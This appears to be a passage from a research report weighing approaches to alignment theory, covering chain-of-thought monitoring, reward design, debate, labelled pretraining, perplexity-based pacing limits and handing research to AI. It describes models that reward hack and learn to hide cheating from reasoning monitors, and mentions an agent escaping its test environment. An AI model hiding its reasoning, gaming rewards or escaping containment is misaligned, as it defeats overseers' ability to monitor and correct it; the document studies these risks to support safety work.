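The main objection to publishing such data is that competitors will read it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's figures on how well successive models predict text. Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent figures for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So developers sometimes share sensitive measurements, at least once a rival has gone first.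 But both sets of figures describe pretraining, and most of the gaps in the table concern post-training.

### Leaving written reasoning unrewarded

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can monitor this text for signs of intent to misbehave. The main reason to expect this to work, given in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model needs the written steps to reach its answer. The paper also warns that developers could lose this advantage by changing the rewards or adopting architectures that reason without words.

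*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and elsewhere. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. A more specific request is that no reward or penalty should depend on the content of a model's reasoning.

Even under that rule, training changes the reasoning, because rewarding the answer makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning. The rule only ensures that two chains of thought receive the same reward if they lead to equally good answers.

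Suppose a coding model can solve a task honestly, which passes the tests 30% of the time, or cheat, which always passes. When it cheats, it sometimes admits this in its reasoning (open cheating) and sometimes doesn't (silent cheating). If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, honest attempts earn 0.3 on average and both kinds of cheating earn 1. This is a bad reward, but a monitor can catch the open cheating and the developer can repair the tests. If the developer instead subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning admits to cheating, open cheating earns 0, honest attempts still earn 0.3 on average and silent cheating still earns 1.

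In 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues) reported that a model penalized for suspicious reasoning learned to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. The share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, that share stayed about the same.

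This is good evidence that the request matters, but it is harder to tell whether developers comply. Korbak and colleagues ask them only to consider the effects, so almost any decision would comply. Google's figures show the damage in one experimental run, but not how much pressure the production model's reasoning was under. Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper, and OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it gives that a system is safe enough. Yet Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers found OpenAI's Astra model reasoning less in visible text.

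A developer could also follow the rule perfectly and still lose the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some architectural changes increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over the reasoning they write. The researchers call these signs imperfect proxies, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

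On-policy distillation complicates the request further. If the comparison with the teacher includes the student's reasoning, training shapes that reasoning directly. A developer who rewards only answers in the last reinforcement learning run may still give the student the habits of a teacher that learned to hide its intentions. So for 2026 training recipes, the rule of rewarding only answers has to cover the training of every teacher as well.

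Developers can have mundane reasons to reward a model's reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language to make it more readable, although this slightly lowered the model's scores. That reward is unlikely to encourage deception, but a theorist who assumes that developers don't reward reasoning would be wrong about R1.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take the opposite approach and add a post-training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. If a model gives some answer with probability 0.2 on average, but 0.8 after a particular chain of thought, that chain contributes ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, of information. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so training doesn't reward the model for fooling one. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative,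 including one trained against a monitor.

Reasoning in a private code could earn this reward too. The improvement in monitoring suggests that this didn't happen in the experiments, but it might with much longer training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also says that developers may have to intervene in training to keep reasoning readable, or train a second model to translate it. A permanent ban on rewarding reasoning would rule out Bakker and Anwar's method before anyone knew how well it works.

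Hiding the reasoning from the scorer looks like a good default for now because it takes almost no computation. Developers could check the result with two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Any generally capable language model can score both from a prompt.

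### Labelled examples in pretraining

A more ambitious proposal would use pretraining to do much of what reinforcement learning does now. The developer turns whatever would have supplied the reward into a classifier that labels behaviour as good enough or not, then runs it over a large collection of examples. Each example goes into the pretraining data after a marker for its label. When people use the model, the developer puts the marker for good behaviour at the start, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

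Korbak and colleagues tested an early version in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Their models learned from text marked as desirable or undesirable, which reduced undesirable output up to tenfold while largely preserving other abilities. This method also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The models were small, though, and avoiding offensive text is much easier than acting well over a long task.

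The attraction for theorists is that the target has a simple formula. If $\pi_0$ is the distribution without labels, a model that learns the labels perfectly gives

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}.$$

If the classifier always gives the same response the same label, this is the base policy conditioned on success. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty approaches that policy only under special conditions.

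The formula also limits how far the model can exploit a faulty classifier. Suppose 10% of responses are good, and the classifier accepts all of them along with 1% of the bad ones. About 8% of accepted responses are then bad, and a perfectly conditioned model would produce bad responses at that rate. Reinforcement learning against the same classifier could lead to a model that produces only bad responses, because a bad response that passes gets the same reward as a good one.

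A serious objection is that developers want systems that can do things nobody has done, such as founding an unusual company and running it for years without help, and no collection of labelled examples covers such tasks. A system that learns a new variant of Go by playing itself creates its own examples as it improves, but that is reinforcement learning.

Defenders can reply that the developer could sample from the model, label the results, retrain on them and repeat. That might work, but each round would start from a different base policy, so the formula would no longer limit the total change. After enough rounds, the method would resemble the reinforcement learning it was supposed to replace.

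Labels are also least reliable for plans unlike any in the data, and the right label can depend on the system's abilities. An email urging a politician to support a climate bill may be harmless if the system writing it has ordinary human skill, but it could be manipulation if the system can predict and exploit the politician's reactions.

A developer could use labels to train conduct and keep reinforcement learning for ability. This would require less sacrifice, but the finished model would no longer have a simple formula. The developer would have to test by experiment whether the good conduct survived, as was done for alignment pretraining.

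### Debate and its convergence condition

Debate keeps reinforcement learning but changes where the reward comes from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) for questions that a human judge cannot answer unaided. Two copies of a model argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge's verdict determines the reward. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy because the opponent can expose a lie.

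*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. The model must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest in deployment, and the tasks it is given must tolerate some errors.

A simplified calculation shows where the requirements on training and errors come from. Call training converged near equilibrium if neither debater could raise its average chance of winning by more than a small amount $\delta$ by changing strategy. Suppose the model is dishonest on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that being honest on any of them would raise its chance of winning by at least $g$. Changing its strategy on all of those questions would gain at least $\varepsilon g$ on average. Near equilibrium this can't exceed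 $\delta$, so

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\delta}{g}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $g = 0.5$, the model is dishonest on at most 2% of questions. But a dishonest debater might split its case into so many parts that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. If that lowers $g$ to 0.02, the limit rises to 50%. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol that addresses this problem, with an added assumption about the arguments' stability.

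Convergence is just as difficult. The definition of equilibrium compares the model's strategy with every alternative, but reinforcement learning tries only what the model samples. A model that never attempts an honest answer to some kind of question could stop improving and appear to have converged. Buhl and colleagues therefore need a guarantee that training explores enough, and ordinary training methods don't provide one.

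The limit on $\varepsilon$ is an average, too. Over 10,000 tasks, a 2% rate means 200 dishonest answers, and the model could give them on the tasks that matter most and still meet the limit. The guarantee therefore suits work in which no single answer can do much harm.

The guarantee also doesn't automatically carry over to a later stage. Suppose a developer distils the debate-trained model into a student, and the student's average KL divergence from its teacher is 0.02 nats per response on the same questions. That is tiny for long reasoning, but it could still raise the share of dishonest responses from 2% to about 5%. None of the major recipes described earlier includes debate, so a developer who adopted it would have to decide where to put it among the other stages. The guarantee would be simplest to use if debate came last.

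### Two earlier proposals

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposed getting useful work out of models that predict text by carefully choosing what they predict, for example the output of human researchers rather than of a hostile AI. It argued that such models pose the easiest inner alignment problem its authors knew of, because predicting text is a simple objective. It allowed reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way of conditioning the model, and devoted a section to whether the approach could compete commercially.

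Developers instead made reinforcement learning a larger part of training, and many removed the penalty. The paper's first author, Evan Hubinger, worked at Anthropic, so lack of access to a developer is a poor explanation for this. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, Anthropic now has thousands of reinforcement learning environments.

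Figures in the same report suggest why. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 predict text about equally well before post-training, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's measure of general capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A developer who relied on text prediction would have needed a very large improvement in pretraining to make up the difference. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

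These comparisons show that the gains were large and that a developer who waited for a safer method would have fallen behind. They don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty or rule out that a safer method could have produced the same gains.

Step-by-step supervision seemed to have a better chance of adoption, since its supporters had evidence that it improved performance. It rewards each correct step of a solution, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one reward model on steps and another on outcomes, then had each choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem. The step-based model chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the outcome-based model.

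OpenAI argued that the method was also safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. If so, developers would give up nothing by adopting it.

In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek lists rewarding individual reasoning steps among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model that scores steps invites reward hacking, so the developer has to keep retraining it.

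DeepSeek agreed that such a model is good at choosing among finished solutions, which is what OpenAI had tested, but found that its advantage in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. The two findings are compatible, and the 2023 evidence supported changing the training method less strongly than it seemed to.

DeepSeek tried step-by-step supervision and dropped it for technical reasons, and neither case suggests that developers ignore safety proposals on principle. These are only two cases, but in both, developers chose a method that produced more capability for the effort over one that was easier to analyse, and nothing obliged their competitors to give up that capability too.

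### Limits measured by perplexity

An agreement among developers could remove the competitive penalty. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed one in which developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25 at every position has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

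Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that without shared rules, cautious developers will be left behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

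Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the effort but saw three problems with basing a limit on perplexity. According to 凤凰网科技, the first is that perplexity does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, as the scores of o1 and o3 illustrate. The second is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

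That last drawback matters especially to theorists. If *Conditioning Predictive Models* is right that prediction is the easiest objective to align, the limit would restrict the training stage they understand best and leave developers free to expand the one they understand less well. OpenAI's monitoring study partly supports the limit, because it found that better prediction also increased what models could do without visible reasoning. A limit on perplexity would slow that change, but it would not slow the growing control over written reasoning that reinforcement learning can bring.

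Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability improved 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for all developers, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because the developers in the data were also free to improve pretraining, and a limit would give them a reason to move that effort into post-training.

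Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a developer could evade the limit. A capable model could assign zero probability to any text containing the letter Z, which would make its measured perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but a switch from predicting one token at a time to predicting several could be a genuine improvement and still make perplexity scores incomparable. The limit depends on a particular pretraining objective, just as the KL theorem depends on a penalty.

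Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes Kaplan's concern that developers could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train without yet using them. Capability could then jump when the limit rose or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay could be valuable and developers could add limits on post-training later. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

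### The risk of standardizing a poor method

An agreement among developers that removes the disadvantage of being cautious also makes mistakes harder to correct. If developers had all committed to step-by-step supervision in 2023, when OpenAI had evidence that it was safer and more effective, they would have been rewarding written reasoning directly. Two years later, researchers from several of the same companies warned that the ability to monitor such reasoning was fragile. Rewarding correct steps is less dangerous than penalizing admissions of cheating, but training with a reward model that can be fooled might still teach a model to write reasoning that only looks right.

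Requiring a KL penalty would also have been a mistake, but for a different reason. The Bayesian theorem would still have applied, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved true quality no more than stopping training earlier did, and the developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty prevented their model from improving. Making training easier to analyse justifies a loss of capability only if the analysis leads to a useful conclusion about safety.

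Keeping records carries little of this risk, since a developer can save checkpoints under any training method. Hiding reasoning from the scorer is also easy to reverse. Adopting debate or labelled pretraining would be much harder to undo once a developer had rebuilt its data and software around it, so it would be sensible to try the method on one production-scale model first.

Agreements could instead specify a property of the finished model, such as legible reasoning, and let developers choose how to achieve it. That would allow either Bakker and Anwar's reward or no reward at all, but it would give developers a reason to train for the measure of the property rather than the property itself. Larsen and colleagues expect to amend a perplexity standard as its flaws appear. Recipes change about once a year, so a standard for post-training would probably need revising at least that often.

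## Dividing effort among the three approaches

Funders of alignment theory have to divide their money among modelling the current pipeline, seeking results that don't depend on it, and persuading developers to train differently. The best split depends mostly on how long a result's assumptions will last, how long the result takes to produce, when someone needs it, and whether developers will listen. The record since 2022 gives rough estimates of the first two.

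### How long theory has taken so far

For each method, the table shows the number of months from the recipe that made the method prominent to early research on it. The recipe dates come from Lambert and Timbers.

| Method | Recipe | Early study of performance | Early work on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | InstructGPT, March 2022 | Gao and colleagues' over-optimization curves, October 2022 (7 months) | *Conditioning Predictive Models*, February 2023 (11 months) |
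| RLVR | Tülu 3, November 2024 | *RL's Razor*, September 2025 (10 months) | OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining, March 2026 (16 months) |
| MOPD | MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026 | Acikgoz and colleagues, September 2026 (8 months) | None known by December 2026 (11 months so far) |

A good study of performance has therefore appeared seven to ten months after each recipe. These are early papers, though, so they show how quickly the fastest teams can work. The theorem that bounds what a given amount of preference data can achieve came out in September 2026, four and a half years after InstructGPT. The MOPD entry is also generous, because that study used one teacher at a time and proved no theorem.

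The starting date for MOPD is debatable too. Acikgoz and colleagues cite papers on simple on-policy distillation from 2023 and 2024, well before developers used it to merge many teachers. If we count from 2023, the delay is about three years instead of eight months. They also cite three other 2026 studies of how such distillation works, which suggests that few theorists studied it until developers were using it. Someone who followed research papers instead of product reports could have started two years earlier, but would have risked studying a method that nobody adopted.

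To estimate how long assumptions last, we can track five components of the recipe from 2022 to 2026, which gives 20 year-to-year comparisons. The component stayed the same in six, changed for the student but not for its teachers in two, and changed in the other twelve. Even if we count the two partial cases as survivals, an average of only 40% of components survived each year. Four of the five survived into 2023, but none survived into 2025. These figures come from the most novel recipes, so they overstate the turnover at a developer that keeps an old one, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3. Pretraining on a general corpus and learning by gradient descent survived throughout.

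### Performance and goals

The work on goals in the table came later and is also weaker. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues mostly in words, and OpenAI tested whether a known effect still appeared under a new training method but offered no theory to explain the result.

One reason is that performance is much easier to measure than goals. For example, Acikgoz and colleagues varied the length of the SFT warmup before distillation from 25 to 348 steps. The student's final accuracy rose from 30.9% after 25 steps to about 35% after 75 to 150 steps. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the loss on held-out examples levelled off, so a developer could use that loss to decide when to end the warmup. An experiment like this needs a measure of the outcome that everyone accepts, and there isn't one for goals.

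The kind of prediction also differs. Simon and colleagues want their theory of deep learning to predict average behaviour accurately rather than set strict bounds on the worst case. That is sensible for accuracy or loss. But if a model deceives its users in one conversation out of 100,000, most averages will barely change, and that conversation may be what an alignment researcher cares about most. Simon and colleagues do hope the theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for safety work.

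Developers have their own reason to fund theories of performance, because better predictions save them expensive training runs. A funder concerned with alignment should probably leave most of that work to them and ask how each proposal's results would bear on goals.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an assumption about the current training recipe has a 50% chance of remaining true each year. A one-year project that relies on it has a 50% chance of finishing while the assumption still holds. If AI tools triple the speed of research, the project takes four months and the chance rises to $0.5^{1/3}$, or about 79%. But if recipes also start changing three times as fast, the chance returns to 50%.

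In general, the chance that an assumption still holds when a project ends is $2^{-T/h}$, where $T$ is the length of the project and $h$ is the half-life of the assumption. The chance depends only on the ratio of the two, so faster research helps theorists only to the extent that it speeds up theory more than it speeds up changes to training recipes.

Now compare a three-year project whose assumption has a 90% chance of surviving each year.

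| Project | Current speeds | Research three times as fast | Research and recipes both three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 50% annual survival | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Three years, 90% annual survival | 73% | 90% | 73% |

At current speeds, the longer project is more likely to produce a valid result, but it would take three years, which is too late for anyone who needs the result in two. If research went three times as fast, the project would finish in one year, soon enough to be useful. But if faster AI progress also moved the deadline from two years away to eight months away, the result would still come too late.

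An assumption also has to hold until someone uses the result. If the one-year project starts today and its result is needed in two years, the chance is only 25%. A theorist who waited a year and modelled whatever recipe was then in use would have a 50% chance. Work with short-lived assumptions is therefore best done close to when people need it, while work with durable assumptions should start early. (Waiting has costs that this calculation ignores, such as the experience a theorist would have gained from the first attempt.)

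A request to developers can change the survival rate itself. Suppose a developer that agrees to keep some feature of its training has a 90% chance of keeping it for the year. If the developer is 20% likely to agree, the one-year project's chance rises from 50% to 58%. If it is 70% likely to agree, the project's chance rises to 78%, which is nearly as good as tripling the speed of research. This is a reason to start with requests that place little burden on developers.

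Real changes don't arrive at a steady rate, as 2023 and 2025 show, so the formula is useful for comparing projects but not for forecasting.

### How fast AI development is speeding up

The most detailed evidence on the pace of development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff members. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training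 compute does not explain it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and counting that increase brings AI's own share below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

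$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46, and doubling both labour and compute speeds it up by a factor of 2. Proofs need very little compute, so AI labour might speed up mathematical theory more than it speeds up the search for new recipes. That would help theorists only with the mathematical part of their work.

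Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives no measurement to support this, so the October report is the better evidence, though the situation may have changed since.

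None of these sources measures how often recipes change. A developer could double its rate of progress by adding tasks to an existing reinforcement learning stage, and every assumption about that stage would still hold. But new recipes can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which came from a change in post-training.

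Acceleration also affects how soon people will need the results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Such an extrapolation is weak grounds for abandoning every long project, but planning no results for the next year would mean betting that it is wrong.

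### Faster proofs and the choice of model

AI's progress in mathematics has been much more dramatic. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The same month, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run.

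Those famous conjectures came with exact statements, but a theorist of training has to decide what statement to prove, which is usually the hard part. Aouad and colleagues' bound on preference data has a short proof, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that the bound follows from this assumption, but not that the assumption holds for a real reward model.

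If proofs take up 20% of a one-year project and AI makes them instantaneous, the project still takes more than nine months. In the illustration above, its chance of finishing with a valid assumption rises only from 50% to 57%.

Faster proofs would help more if theorists used them to compare theoretical models. Given ten candidate descriptions of distillation, an AI system could derive a prediction from each, and experiments could eliminate the descriptions whose predictions fail. This should work well for predictions about accuracy or over-optimization, but it would work badly for predictions about goals until researchers agree on what to measure. The automated researchers of Chen and colleagues similarly depended on benchmarks for the failures they were fixing.

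AI proofs can also overturn assumptions sooner. Many results in computer science relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Those results lost that support when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A result that doesn't depend on any training recipe may still depend on a conjecture that turns out to be false.

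### Whether to leave later theory to AI

If AI can already prove famous conjectures, perhaps theorists should concentrate on today's models and leave the theory of later systems to later AI. John Wentworth, whose plan starts from natural abstraction, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, have argued about this online. Both expect AI methods to change fundamentally before AI becomes vastly more capable than people, but they disagree about what people must understand before handing the research over to AI.

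Wentworth thinks people must understand a lot about what generalizes beyond current methods before they hand alignment research to AI. Otherwise an AI could produce research that looks good to its users but fails when the methods change, and the users would have no way to tell. Wentworth calls work that only looks good "slop", and thinks it is more likely to lead to disaster than AI that schemes against people. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* calls this view plausible. A safe handover would also require that the AI's more powerful successors stay aligned. Wentworth considers these two problems the core of aligning superintelligence, so people can't avoid them by delegating.

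Greenblatt thinks people could come to trust an AI by examining its judgement, research taste and reasoning in other kinds of work, without having to evaluate its theories about future methods. Greenblatt also asked whether handing the work to another group of humans would need a full solution first. Wentworth answered that it would depend on the details with humans, but that handing the work to aliens would fail. Greenblatt guessed that careful use of current strategies, with substantial experimentation, could reduce the risk from a handover to perhaps 25%, and was open to a much lower figure. Wentworth found this hard to imagine.

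Part of the disagreement is about how research fields progress. Greenblatt pointed out that in medicine, mechanical engineering and deep learning, most productive work improves small parts that combine easily. Wentworth replied that deep learning works this way only because someone has already solved its central problems. Greenblatt answered that many people didn't notice when that happened, so it can be reasonable to build on an approach before it is clear that it will be enough. If alignment progresses the way Greenblatt describes, models of today's pipeline will combine into something useful, but if Wentworth is right, most of them will be useless after the next fundamental change.

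Some of the earlier results make Greenblatt's position harder to defend. Bakman and colleagues proved that good test results can't guarantee good behaviour after an update, and Baines and colleagues found that what their models endorsed in conversation was a poor guide to what the models chose. Judging an AI researcher by its conduct on other work would rely on evidence of this kind. But neither result shows that such evidence is worthless, and people routinely delegate to other people on evidence that is no better.

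People also don't have to delegate everything at once. They can already leave proofs to AI where software checks them, and choose the assumptions themselves. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* suggests that if slop is the main danger, the interests of capabilities and alignment researchers converge, since both want AI that produces sound research.

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that AI will work out a theory of deep learning before people do, and they don't accept it as a reason to stop. In their broader case for the theory, they argue that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary and that it is difficult to regulate a technology we can't clearly describe. This gives people a reason to understand the theory themselves. They also want the theory to be simple and intuitive. A correct theory that only an AI could follow might still help developers train better models, but it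 would help regulators much less.

On both views, the deadline for the work being budgeted is the handover of research to AI models, which may come well before superintelligence. On Wentworth's view, the general theory has to be ready by then. On Greenblatt's, researchers need to understand the particular models that will take over the research well enough by then, so modelling the current pipeline becomes more valuable as the handover gets closer.

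### Which conditions favour each approach

Modelling the current pipeline makes most sense when someone will use the result within about a year and can measure whether it was right. The best targets are components that developers are likely to reuse, such as training a model on its own samples. Theorists who work for a developer have a large advantage because they know how its models are trained. An outside group that would need two years to model one developer's exact sequence of stages should probably choose something else.

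General results are a better choice when the deadline is distant or unknown, and when a limit or counterexample would be useful in itself. A theorem about which tests are insufficient can immediately change what evaluators do, whichever training method comes next. The case for general results is weaker when the aim is to predict an AI's goals, because a general theory of goals would need either a good account of what networks learn easily or a way to read their concepts, and both could well take longer than three years. Someone who expects a handover to AI within a year should put little money into such a theory, unless they agree with Wentworth that nothing else will work.

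Requests to developers are worth the effort if complying would burden them little or their competitors would have to follow the same rule, and if theorists already have a result that compliance would make useful. A request for better records easily meets the first condition, but a request to give up a capable training method usually doesn't.

The three approaches also inform one another. Gao and colleagues' measurements of one recipe gave Aouad and colleagues a curve to explain with a general theorem. To apply that theorem, theorists need developers to report the KL divergence of whole responses. Those figures would show where the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful, and so where it is worth modeling the particular pipeline.

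Theorists can also write papers so that more of their results still hold when a training recipe changes. Aouad and colleagues derived their two limits separately, so one of them still applies to RLVR. Separating assumptions like this adds little time to a project and lets the next theorist replace the part that failed without starting again.
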